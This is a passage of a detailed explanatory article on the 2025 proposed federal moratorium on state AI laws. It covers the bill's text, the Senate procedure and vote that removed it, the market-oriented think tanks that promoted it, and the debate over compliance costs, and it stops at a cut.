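# Market-oriented think tanks and the 2025 proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws

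## What the moratorium would have done and how the Senate removed it

The AI moratorium was a clause in the 2025 US budget bill that would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate artificial intelligence. The House of Representatives passed the bill with the clause on 22 May 2025, but the Senate struck the clause on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Think tanks that favor free markets and light regulation, including the R Street Institute, the Abundance Institute and the Cato Institute, had made much of the public case for a pause. Adam Thierer of R Street had promoted a version of the idea as a "learning period". After the vote, many of these groups pressed for other ways to override state AI laws.

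Congress had passed very little AI legislation by then, apart from a law on sexually explicit deepfakes. American legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, the great majority of them at state level, according to *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025), a guide that Thierer wrote with Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas at Austin. Supporters of the moratorium called the result a "patchwork", meaning many differing state laws that bind the same company at once.

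Their remedy was federal preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, federal law displaces state law where the two conflict or where Congress means to be the only regulator of a whole field. Congress can also explicitly forbid state rules, which is called express preemption. The moratorium was of this last type, and it would not have replaced the state AI rules with federal ones.

The choice of a budget bill affected both how many votes the moratorium needed and which rules it had to meet. An ordinary bill often needs 60 of the 100 senators to get past a filibuster, but budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain fiscal bills by a simple majority, and Republicans held 53 seats. The Byrd rule bars provisions without a real budgetary purpose from these bills. Any senator may object to such a provision, the presiding officer rules on the advice of the Senate parliamentarian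 (a nonpartisan adviser on procedure), and waiving the rule takes 60 votes. Frazier and Thierer thought the moratorium was most likely to fail two of the rule's six tests, which require that a provision affect federal spending or revenue and that this effect be more than incidental to some other policy aim.

### The House text

Section 43201 of H.R. 1 opened with $500 million for the Department of Commerce to modernize its computer systems with commercial AI. Subsection (c), the moratorium, would have barred states and their political subdivisions, for ten years from enactment, from enforcing any law or regulation "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, reproduced the clause in full in its *Guide to Congress' proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*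 (2025).

The bill defines a model as a software component that uses AI technology to turn a defined set of inputs into outputs, and a system as any hardware, tool or utility that runs at least partly on AI. An automated decision system is a computational process whose score, classification or recommendation materially influences or replaces human decision making. The process can use machine learning, statistics or data analytics, so the definition would cover a traditional statistical formula for calculating credit scores.

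The moratorium would have banned only the enforcement of state AI laws, so states could still have passed new ones. In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, called new laws "unlikely" if states could not enforce them.

Under the moratorium's exceptions, a state could still enforce a law whose primary purpose and effect was to remove legal obstacles to AI, or to speed its adoption by streamlining permits, zoning, procurement and similar procedures. It could not enforce substantive requirements on AI, including those on design, performance, data handling, documentation, civil liability and taxes, unless federal law imposed the requirement or a generally applicable law imposed it in the same way on non-AI systems with comparable functions. Fees and bonds had to be reasonable,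 cost-based and equal for AI and comparable systems. Separately, states could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty.

The text is ambiguous about whether a state law had to meet all of the first three of these conditions or only one. It joins them with "and", so a strict reader could require all three, and hardly any consumer protection statute has the primary purpose of promoting AI. Frazier and Thierer read the conditions as alternatives, any one of which would exempt a law. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who defended the clause, seems to have read them the same way. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that he told a House hearing that states would stay free to enforce consumer protection laws that do not target AI specifically.

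Shortly before the House passed the bill by 215 votes to 214, House Republicans limited the ban to AI "entered into interstate commerce" and added the exemption for criminal penalties. A spokesperson for the Energy and Commerce Committee told the IAPP that the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. Cantwell read the text to mean that a state could still prosecute someone for spreading a sexually explicit deepfake, but the person depicted could no longer rely on a state law that let victims of AI-generated images sue. Representative Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, tried to have the whole clause removed but lost in the House Rules Committee.

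### Colorado's AI law and an ordinary consumer statute

Colorado's 2024 AI act, SB24-205, is the natural test case. It covered "high-risk" AI systems, broadly those that weigh heavily in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. It required developers of these systems, and the "deployers" who use them, to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable algorithmic discrimination. Its other requirements included disclosure, risk management and impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

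Suppose a Denver employer buys software from an out-of-state vendor to rank job applicants. The moratorium would have covered the software because its recommendations shape human decisions, which makes it an automated decision system, and because selling it across state lines puts it into interstate commerce. The Colorado act regulates the software by requiring care and paperwork from both vendor and employer, and none of the moratorium's exceptions would have protected the act. It aimed to prevent discrimination rather than ease the adoption of AI. Its performance and documentation requirements did not come from federal law, and they would not have applied to an employer who sorted the same résumés with a paper checklist. The criminal exemption did not cover the act because it relied on civil enforcement. Under the moratorium, Colorado could not have enforced the act until 2035.

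The state could still have enforced a general ban on deceptive trade practices against a vendor that lied about the software's accuracy, because the ban is a generally applicable law that treats AI and non-AI products alike. Colorado's general antidiscrimination law would have survived for the same reason, and an applicant whom the software rejected because of race could still have sued. But the state could not have enforced the duties that applied before anyone was rejected.

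Frazier and Thierer advised states to write technology-neutral laws, which treat an act the same way whether or not AI was used. Their own example shows how hard that could be. They suggested that a state worried about AI bias in lending might strengthen its antidiscrimination rules for all automated decision-making systems that lenders use. But automated decision systems were one of the three things the clause protected, so it would arguably also have blocked a law that covered all of them but nothing else.

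The act never took effect. Its start date was postponed from February to June 2026, and on 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat whom Frazier and Thierer count among the moratorium's supporters, signed a narrower replacement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that the new act drops the duty of care. It still requires notices and an opportunity for human review when automated tools materially influence an important decision, so the House clause would have blocked it too.

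### The Byrd rule and the broadband money

By itself, a ban on enforcing state laws neither spends nor raises federal money. Supporters of the House version could point to the $500 million that accompanied the ban, and could argue that a single national market would raise tax revenue. Inside Global Tech (2025), a legal blog, concluded that the House language would probably still have broken the Byrd rule. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee and came to champion the clause, chose not to test that language against the rule.

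On 5 June Cruz released a version that made the moratorium a condition of grants from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.45 billion fund that pays states to extend internet access. The text, which the Transparency Coalition printed in *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025), added $500 million to BEAD and let states spend program money on AI infrastructure. A state that took money had to certify that it was complying with a ten-year moratorium worded almost identically to the House's. If it failed to comply, the Commerce Department could "deobligate" (cancel) its grant. A state could in principle keep its AI laws by forgoing the money. Unlike the House's version, the new text exempted requirements under any "generally applicable law, such as a body of common law", and it dropped the House's exemption for criminal penalties.

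Cruz and Cantwell's staff disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz described the measure as an optional $500 million program that left technology-neutral state laws alone, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*. Cantwell's staff argued in *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding* that the text let the government cancel existing BEAD awards and attach the new conditions when it paid the money out again. New funds worth 1.2 percent of the program could therefore extend the conditions to all of it.

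Mackenzie Arnold and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, thought a court would most likely read the text as Cantwell's staff did. Their memo, *Two Byrd Rule Problems With the AI Moratorium* (2025), also pointed out that under the clause no participating state "may enforce" its AI laws, and that courts had read similar language in the Airline Deregulation Act as letting private companies sue. An AI company could therefore have gone to court to block a state law even if the Commerce Department withheld no money. For a state that had taken the money, the effect would have been very close to that of the House's outright ban.

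The parliamentarian cleared the provision around 21 June, then reopened the review over whether its conditions applied to $500 million or $42 billion. The second ruling accepted the provision so long as the conditions applied only to the new $500 million, as Axios reported in *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025). The Byrd rule therefore did not remove the moratorium. On the afternoon of 30 June, Arnold and Bullock maintained that the text still had both flaws, but by then the lack of votes was a more pressing problem.

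Tying AI to broadband had solved a procedural problem but gave every state with rural broadband plans a reason to worry. Opponents came to include 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to a release from Cantwell's side of the committee, *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Donald Trump's former press secretary, led the governors. MeriTalk reported that more than 260 state lawmakers signed a separate letter, and according to Inside Privacy, the legislators who objected came from all 50 states. Unions, faith groups and parents of children who had died after online harms also opposed the moratorium. Think tanks did not divide neatly by party. Cantwell's release lists both the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress among the opponents.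 Supporters included the White House technology advisers Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, as well as companies such as Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg Government (2025) called the measure a top priority for those companies.

### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most vocal Republican critic. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers' voices from imitation, and she had argued since May that Congress should not suspend state protections before passing federal ones. On Sunday 29 June she announced a deal with Cruz to shorten the pause from ten years to five. States that accepted the pause would get access to the $500 million. The Hill's *GOP senators reach deal on AI regulation ban* listed the new exemptions for state laws on unfair or deceptive practices, children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and publicity rights,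 meaning a person's control over the commercial use of their name, image or voice.

An exempt state law kept its protection only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. In *The AI Moratorium* (2025), a commentary published the same evening, Arnold and Bullock concluded that this condition applied to the whole list of exempt laws, partly because of where a comma fell. On that reading, the ELVIS Act would probably have failed the condition, because its burden falls almost entirely on AI companies, and Blackburn would have gained nothing from her bargaining. Jody Calemine (2025) of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, told senators that the compromise was in one respect worse than the original, because it would have subjected even common-law claims such as fraud and negligence to the burden test.

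R Street took the opposite view in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*, arguing that the deal simply named some of the generally applicable laws that the moratorium would have spared anyway. This argument has some merit. Cantwell's own summary describes the ELVIS Act as covering any simulation of a person's voice, which a human impersonator can produce as well as a machine, so a court might have found the burden proportionate. But until a court ruled, a state attorney general deciding whether to bring a case would not have known whether the moratorium spared the law.

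The deal lasted less than a day. Blackburn backed out, saying in a statement to Axios (2025) that the language was "not acceptable to those who need these protections the most". Cruz told the Senate that "outside interests" were to blame for the failure and that President Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement". He offered the compromise on Blackburn's behalf, as amendment 2602, and then withdrew it.

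### The vote of 1 July

Press accounts disagree about who sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium, probably because senators filed more than one. Cantwell and Senator Edward Markey, another Democrat, of Massachusetts, had filed amendment 2763 to strike the provision, but the Senate adopted amendment 2814 instead. The U.S. Senate's printed text lists Blackburn as proposer, "for herself and Ms. Cantwell", and its operative text is "Strike section 40012." The Senate Press Gallery's log (2025) records its adoption at 4:24 a.m., during an all-night series of votes on the budget bill. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote against the amendment. The bill passed shortly after noon, 51 to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

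The 99–1 vote is weaker evidence of opposition to the moratorium than it appears, though opponents have often cited it as a near-unanimous rejection. Cruz voted to strike the moratorium. After the compromise collapsed, he had proposed adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no count, but Blackburn asked for a recorded vote (Axios, 2025). Senators who had favored the moratorium an hour earlier had nothing to gain by going on record for a lost cause and defying their own governors. Tillis's lone vote against striking doesn't show the size of the pro-moratorium camp either, since he opposed the wider budget bill and voted against it that same day.

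The contest was much closer before Blackburn abandoned the compromise. Axios calculated that the amendment to strike the moratorium needed four Republican votes if every Democrat supported it. Caitlin Andrews of the IAPP, in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*, counted four Republican senators who had vocally opposed the provision from the start, including Blackburn. On those figures, her agreement to the compromise left the opponents one vote short, and her change of mind gave them a majority. This is a rough count, as other Republicans may have had private doubts. Cruz later said that the compromise could have "passed easily" had Blackburn stayed, according to Brown and O'Brien's Associated Press report, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Nobody can check that, because he withdrew it before a vote. With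 the compromise in it, the bill would also have had to pass the House again. The House had first passed it by a single vote, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, was among the members refusing to support a final bill with the AI language.

The vote shows that by four in the morning on 1 July the moratorium had no majority, and that almost no senator would risk political harm to defend it publicly. The vote did not commit the 99 senators who removed the moratorium to leaving AI regulation to the states. Cantwell said afterwards that she looked forward to a national framework, and by 2026 Senator Blackburn was praising a White House call for "one rulebook for AI", as quoted by her office in *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*.

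## How the think tanks developed and promoted the pause

Adam Thierer proposed the pause a year before it appeared in the House bill, when he was as worried about federal regulators as about the states. The R Street Institute published his paper, *Getting AI Policy Right Through a Learning Period Moratorium*, on 29 May 2024, shortly after Colorado's governor signed SB24-205. Thierer counted more than 700 federal and state AI proposals, over 100 of them in Congress. He also complained about the Biden administration's long executive order on AI and a call by one of its top technology officials for "an army of auditors".

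He asked Congress to rule out a new general-purpose AI regulator, new AI licensing schemes and "open-ended algorithmic liability". He also wanted it to preempt state and local rules that interfered with a competitive national market. Existing laws, such as those on civil rights and consumer protection, would still apply to AI, and policymakers could fill gaps where they found harm.

Thierer also wanted Congress to make federal agencies review which of their existing policies covered AI, whether those policies already overregulated it, and how AI might improve government services. If a national framework proved unworkable, he suggested that states agree on similar light rules among themselves, perhaps through multistate compacts.

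### How the 2024 proposal differed from the House clause

| | Thierer's 2024 paper | House clause, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrained | Federal, state and local | State and local only |
| Laws affected | New AI mandates | AI-specific laws already passed as well as new ones |
| Regulators and licensing | No new general-purpose AI regulator or AI licensing scheme | No enforcement of state AI licensing rules unless an exception applied; no limit on federal ones |
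| Liability | No "open-ended algorithmic liability" | No AI-specific civil liability under state law |
| Left to the states | Some traditional subjects, including education, insurance and law enforcement | No subject as such; generally applicable laws, laws that ease AI adoption, and criminal penalties |
| Length | Not specified | Ten years |
| Accompanying measure | Agency review of existing policy | $500 million for Commerce Department computer systems |

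For a state such as Colorado, the most important question was whether a moratorium covered existing laws or only new ones. A pause on new mandates would not affect laws the state had already passed, while a ban on enforcement would suspend them too. Thierer himself did not apply this distinction consistently. By April 2025 he was listing Colorado's act, then almost a year old but not yet in effect, among the "new" laws that a moratorium might limit.

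The journalist Gideon Lichfield, a former editor-in-chief of *WIRED*, thought the House clause "much broader than Thierer's original proposal". He took that proposal to cover only rules that constrain AI developers. In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium on State AI Laws*, Lichfield (2025) favored a pause limited to such rules. He was right that the clause went further, since it would have reached laws on how people use AI, such as New Hampshire's ban on deepfakes in political campaigns. But he understated the scope of the 2024 paper. Thierer had cited Colorado's act as a warning, and that act binds employers and lenders that use AI as well as the companies that build it.

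### From R Street to the House committee

In early 2025 R Street also opposed individual state AI bills. It testified against a Connecticut bill in February, and in March Thierer warned in *The Hill* that states could "derail" the AI revolution.

Thierer took the idea to Congress on 3 April. A working group of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had asked for advice on a federal privacy law, including a question about state AI laws. In *Comments of R Street Institute on a Learning Period Moratorium*, Thierer (2025) told the group that Congress should ideally preempt state and local rules that impinge on interstate "algorithmic commerce and speech". He doubted that Congress could agree on the contents of a national framework, so he offered the moratorium as a fallback. It would still have limited new federal rules as well as state ones. At a minimum, he wanted it to stop states from regulating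 the power or capabilities of the largest "frontier" models, as California had tried to do in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. He suggested that Congress also consider extending the moratorium to discrimination laws like Colorado's.

Five weeks later, on 9 May, he and Kevin Frazier made the case to a wider policy audience with *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer 2025), published in Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security. They again asked for preemption first and a moratorium if that proved too hard in the short term. They advised Congress to limit exceptions and listed fewer than Thierer had in 2024. They mentioned local policing and education decisions about government use of algorithms as possible exceptions, but left out insurance. They accepted that Congress might eventually add light federal rules, such as minimum transparency standards for some frontier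 systems, but considered the details "secondary" to taking the power away from the states first.

The House committee published its clause on Sunday 11 May and approved it that week. On 21 May, the day before the full House voted, Thierer testified to the committee's subcommittee on commerce, manufacturing and trade. In *AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership*, he endorsed the committee's text and asked for a moratorium on "state and local regulations". He no longer asked for limits on federal rules, and said that Congress could enact more of them as part of a national framework. He was probably adapting his request to a clause that bound only the states. The change of administration does not fully explain the shift, because Donald Trump had been president for over two months when Thierer filed his April comments.

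The question-and-answer page that Thierer and Frazier wrote for R Street, last updated on 3 June, was meant for people following the Senate debate and made no formal request of Congress. Of the pieces Thierer put his name to before the vote, it came closest to expressing a reservation about the bill's definitions. He and Frazier called the definitions "broad", noted that the bill did not define "regulating", and warned that phrases such as "comparable functions" could lead to litigation. They were unsure whether the ban would cover state laws that set up voluntary schemes. They did not ask for changes to the wording, and suggested that courts might read any ambiguity in the states' favor.

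Thierer had been less cautious on 23 May, when Justin Hendrix, the editor of the website Tech Policy Press, published eight experts' views on the clause's scope and definitions in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* (Hendrix 2025). Thierer expressed no doubts about the scope or the definitions, and said the moratorium "would rightly limit" attempts at backdoor AI regulation through rules on automated decision-making. That is hard to reconcile with the advice he and Frazier gave on biased lending, which recommended rules of that kind.

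### Evidence of influence on the bill

Thierer said in an interview that he had floated the moratorium in his 2024 paper but had written none of the language before Congress. He praised that language as "an ambitious approach". The interview appears in *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, a news report that R Street excerpted on its website.

Kristian Stout also sent the working group comments in April. He directs innovation policy at the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group that is generally skeptical of regulation. The day after the clause appeared, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast (2025) reported that several elements of the bill echoed his comments. Stout defended the moratorium to the same outlet, saying that "we don't really know what AI is yet".

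The committee that wrote the clause had at least two think-tank submissions on state AI laws about a month beforehand. This gave both men a chance to influence the clause, but it does not show that staff worked from either document. The Lawfare article appeared only two days before the text, probably too late to influence it.

The ten-year term is another reason for caution, because Thierer had not specified a length in the 2024 paper, the April comments or the Lawfare article. According to Tech Policy Press' *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation*, Senator Ted Cruz praised a "ten-year internet tax moratorium" passed by Congress in 1998 at a hearing on 8 May. (The original term was three years, and Congress later extended it.) Thierer had used the same law as a model since 2024, so Cruz may have taken the comparison from him, though it was a familiar one in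 technology policy.

There is better evidence that Thierer shaped the public argument. IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, an early article on the clause, cited the Lawfare article. The Consumer Choice Center, an advocacy group that opposes consumer regulation, relied on his articles in *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a large conservative think tank, credited "policy guru Adam Thierer" with the concept.

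### The Abundance Institute, Cato and other allies

Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, defended the clause. He conceded to Hendrix that its definition of AI was arguably broad enough to cover advanced spreadsheets and databases. He had objected to the same breadth in Biden's executive order and in state laws because businesses could not tell whether the rules applied to them. It worried him less in the moratorium, where the only question would be whether a state law singled out AI. If Colorado's act regulated spellcheckers as AI, he said, the moratorium would block that too, "and that's a good thing".

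Chilson's test is simpler than the House clause he was defending, which covered any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out in the same collection that a law can regulate something without singling it out. Chilson was relying on the exception for generally applicable laws to exempt such laws. He also acknowledged, in remarks that Lichfield quoted, that the moratorium might affect some requirements to tell customers they are talking to an AI. He suggested that states rewrite those requirements to cover all similar systems, whether or not they used AI.

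The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gave more conditional support. One of its scholars argued in June 2025 that Congress had prevented earlier patchworks of internet law. In a post after the vote, the same scholar called preemption "likely to be part of a solution" but said the specifics and how it was enacted would matter, and warned against giving federal agencies more unchecked authority over AI. These statements support preemption in principle but do not endorse the House clause.

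Other groups backed the bill with fewer conditions:

- On the day the House committee took up the clause, Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, which belongs to the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), issued a statement of support. Omaar, in *A Moratorium on State AI Regulation Would Boost U.S. AI Competitiveness*, called restraint the most powerful AI policy Congress could enact.
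- Alliance for the Future (2025), a group that opposes most AI regulation, wrote to the Senate's party leaders and to Cruz and Cantwell on 28 May, asking them to keep the House language.
- Americans for Tax Reform, the anti-tax group led by Grover Norquist, urged senators to support Cruz's broadband version and praised the committee for "threading the budgetary needle". After the parliamentarian cleared that version, the group declared that the provision had passed its largest hurdle.

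Some of these allies described a milder measure than the one in the bill. Alliance for the Future told senators that the House language "temporarily prevents new AI-specific state laws from taking effect", and Rinehart wrote that it simply stopped states from creating new AI-specific rules for a while. Both descriptions fit Thierer's 2024 proposal better than the House clause, which barred states from enforcing existing laws as well as new ones.

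Business associations campaigned separately for the moratorium. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) published a joint letter to Senate leaders on 9 June in which a coalition of associations "strongly" supported the ten-year moratorium. The signatories represented companies that would have had to comply with the state laws, so the letter is evidence of what industry wanted and shouldn't count as further support from independent analysts.

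### Disagreements over length, method and federalism

Rinehart supported the moratorium but thought ten years was probably too long. In *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025), published on 17 June, he wrote that he would be "perfectly content" with five, enough time for Congress to study the technology and write a national law. Another AEI writer had more basic doubts. In *As Congress Releases the AI Regulatory Hounds, A Reminder* (2025), posted the week after the vote, this writer recalled having been in the "mushy middle" on preemption and argued that neither Congress nor the states should regulate AI as such. Frazier and Thierer, by contrast, were willing to accept some federal AI rules.

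Some people who supported a moratorium disliked the use of a budget bill to pass it. Andrew Fung of the Progressive Policy Institute, a center-left group that is not one of the market-oriented think tanks, hoped that a moratorium would survive the Senate. But in *The Case for a Targeted AI Moratorium*, Fung (2025) wanted a narrower one and objected to passing it through reconciliation.

Jason Pye rejected the clause outright on libertarian grounds. Pye runs Exiled Policy, a small libertarian policy shop, and used to be a vice president of FreedomWorks, which campaigned for smaller government. In *Let the States Teach the Federal Government How to Regulate AI*, published in RealClearMarkets on 10 June 2025, he accepted that state AI rules impose costs on business and that the country needs a national framework. But he argued that Congress was not working on one, and that until it did, the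 states were the only governments keeping a check on the industry. He especially scorned the broadband condition. In 2016 Cruz had accused the Obama administration of using education grants to "blackmail" states into adopting the Common Core school standards, and Pye thought Cruz was now doing much the same thing. This objection was harder for the moratorium's supporters to dismiss than the Democrats' criticism, because Pye shared most of the supporters' views about regulation.

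Conservative writers also attacked the clause, more out of concern for families than for federalism as a principle. *Federal AI power grab could end state protections for kids and workers* (Cochrane, 2025) appeared on the Fox News website the day after Cruz released his version. *Keeping States From Governing AI Helps Big Tech and Harms Kids* (Tutor, 2025) appeared in the *Daily Signal*, a conservative news site, on 28 June.

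The five-year compromise that Blackburn and Cruz announced the next day matched the length Rinehart had suggested. R Street welcomed it as a path forward. Yaël Ossowski of the Consumer Choice Center also welcomed it, in *Blackburn-Cruz 'AI Moratorium' compromise is a win for tech consumers*. He argued that without a moratorium companies would apply California's rules everywhere, so the strictest states would decide for the whole country. His group published the statement on Monday 30 June, the day Blackburn abandoned the deal.

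## The arguments for the moratorium and the objections to them

The think tanks made four main claims: that a patchwork of state laws would hurt small firms most, that existing law already covered the harms AI might cause, that Congress had passed similar pauses before, and that AI is interstate commerce, which no single state should govern. Some of these claims are better supported than others, and even the well-supported ones do not always justify a clause as broad as the House's.

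### The cost of a patchwork

Even a company with few customers has to read a new law, work out whether it applies and document its compliance. In a conversation published by Lawfare, Frazier said that companies like Meta and Google, unlike startups, have hundreds of lawyers to do this, so the cost is trivial next to their revenue. Frazier and Thierer gave the example of New York's RAISE Act, then still a bill, which would have required AI labs to undergo a yearly outside audit. If several states copied it, they wrote, labs might need different auditors in different states, each measuring different things.

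Supporters usually cited 1,000 bills to illustrate the problem. But the National Conference of State Legislatures, or NCSL (2025), which opposed the moratorium, counted only about 550 in mid-May. MultiState, the bill-tracking firm that published *Which Laws Would the AI Moratorium Block (If It Survives)?*, had a total close to the supporters' figure in June, and the trade publication PYMNTS reported that NCSL's own count had roughly caught up by the fall. The trackers probably disagreed about what makes a bill "AI-related".

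Two later counts separated the bills that affect companies from the rest. One is in the Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI*. The other is in Hayden's *Patchwork or Consensus?* (2026), from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, and uses MultiState's figures for the whole year.

| Count of 2025 state bills | Introduced | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| NCSL, mid-May | About 550 | Not given |
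| MultiState, June | 1,064 | Not given |
| NCSL, fall, reported by PYMNTS | Roughly 1,000 | About 100 |
| MultiState, full year, reported by Hayden | 1,136 | 136, of which 26 directly regulated AI companies |
| Future of Privacy Forum, bills affecting private-sector AI only | 210 | 20 |

The figure of 1,000 was roughly right for bills that touch on AI, but it is a poor guide to how many laws a company would have to follow. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, reviewed the bills in *Mythbusting the supposed 1,000+ AI state bills* (2025) and found that about 40 percent were not really about AI, and that about 90 percent of the rest placed no specific requirements on AI developers.

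Adler's test is a little narrow, because a law can burden businesses that use AI without affecting developers. Private-sector use was the largest category in NCSL's *AI Legislation Trends Across the States* (2025), with 475 bills. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that not all the bills would pass, and they praised those that only set up studies. But they wrote that most state AI bills sought to regulate AI in advance, often to prevent hypothetical harms. They objected most to limits on frontier models and to laws against algorithmic discrimination, which dozens of states had proposed. The Future of Privacy Forum found only 210 bills that could affect private-sector AI, so "most" looks like an exaggeration, though one law like Colorado's can cost a company more than fifty laws that only create task forces.

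The worry about a patchwork of state laws has since become more reasonable. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The AI Patchwork Emerges* (2026), a writer who had called most of the 2025 bills harmless reported that there were now too many substantive ones for one person to follow, with several competing approaches to subjects such as algorithmic pricing. *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026), a survey by the law firm Goodwin, put the year's total above 1,500 bills by June. Hayden still saw no patchwork, because only 33 of the 276 AI-related laws that states passed from 2023 to 2025 placed duties on developers or deployers, but that count excludes 2026.

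### Rinehart's cost estimate

Will Rinehart of AEI tried to estimate the cost of such rules in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). He started from California's official study of two additions to its privacy law. One required businesses to assess the risks of processing personal data, and the other required them to tell consumers about automated decisions and let them opt out.

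The state's economists estimated that risk assessments would cost businesses $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. They assumed that an assessment would take 120 hours in the first year at $56.40 an hour, or $6,768 per business. California's privacy law covered 52,326 businesses, and the economists averaged three scenarios in which a quarter, half or all of them had to do the assessments. They estimated that the rule on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year. They assumed that complying with it would take a programmer 240 to 360 hours, which would cost each business $21,874 to $32,810.

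Rinehart projected that over ten years, at a 2 percent discount rate, these costs would total $4–7 billion for risk assessments and $18–28 billion for automated decisions. He preferred to assume that every covered business would have to comply, which raised the ranges to $8–12 billion and $31–49 billion.

These ten-year totals appear to be roughly ten times too high. A first year at $207 million and nine more at $62 million add up to about $765 million, even before discounting, and the same calculation for automated decisions gives about $3.1 billion. The mistake does not affect the costs per business, which are more useful.

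Rinehart suspected that the official hours were too low, so he asked three AI chatbots to act as compliance officers and make their own estimates. For the first year of risk assessments, Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. He called all the estimates "heroic", and chatbot estimates are no substitute for asking companies what they spent.

A bigger problem for the patchwork argument is that Rinehart estimated the cost of only one state's rules. The argument is about the extra cost of complying with each additional state's laws, which depends on how much the laws differ. A company can reuse most of its paperwork if states copy one another. Frazier and Thierer objected to a group of lawmakers from more than 45 states who were trying to write a uniform law on AI discrimination, but such a law would have reduced the patchwork.

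The California figures also show little about the smallest firms. State privacy laws typically apply only above some threshold of revenue or data, as Frazier and Thierer themselves noted, so many startups would be exempt. Rinehart had chatbots estimate how many hours a company building frontier models would need to comply with the RAISE Act. Their estimate was 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year, or about one full-time employee, and *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart 2025) repeats it. That would be a serious expense for a five-person company but a negligible one for OpenAI.

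Opponents of the moratorium sometimes dismissed the problem of differing state laws too quickly. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that the complaint about a patchwork "rings hollow" because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs all cope with local rules. But federal standards override many state rules for drugs, and car makers have had to meet only two sets of emissions standards, California's and the federal one. Car makers won that arrangement by lobbying Congress after other states began to consider their own rules, according to *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study of how Congress handled earlier technologies.

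Supporters often added that a patchwork of state laws would help China overtake the United States. This is mostly the cost argument with higher stakes, and Frazier and Thierer gave no estimate of how far state laws would slow American labs. Sam Altman of OpenAI, however, told senators that 50 sets of rules would slow his company down. Paperwork on the scale Rinehart estimated for the RAISE Act would hardly slow a lab down, but a state rule that stopped it from releasing a model could.

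### Whether existing law covers the harms

Thierer's second argument was that existing laws already applied to AI companies. In his House testimony, he listed the remedies that would remain under a moratorium, including civil rights law, bans on deceptive practices, product recalls and ordinary lawsuits over defective products. He and Frazier liked to quote Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden and did not favor light regulation. She had said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books".

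The 40 state attorneys general who opposed the clause replied that it would remove state rules on particular AI harms and put nothing in their place. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, similarly called a moratorium without a federal plan "the worst of both worlds" in an op-ed excerpted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*.

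Frazier and Thierer answered that courts and regulators could keep applying existing statutes, and that Congress could still pass new ones. Both points are true, but they don't fully answer the objection, because some of the state laws did things that general law does not. Colorado's act, for example, covered software suppliers, which Fu and Phillips-Robins point out are harder to sue under ordinary discrimination law than employers or landlords. Utah's law requires some businesses to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI, while silence about a chatbot may not count as deception under an ordinary fraud statute.

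Other state laws add much less. Hayden, though a critic of broad preemption, wrote that many of them confirm that conduct that is already illegal remains so when someone uses AI to do it. Blocking such laws would have done the public little harm, but because they also add little to companies' compliance costs, the think tanks could not count them as part of a burdensome patchwork.

### Three disputed cases

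The hardest laws to classify were those that dealt partly with technology and partly with something else.

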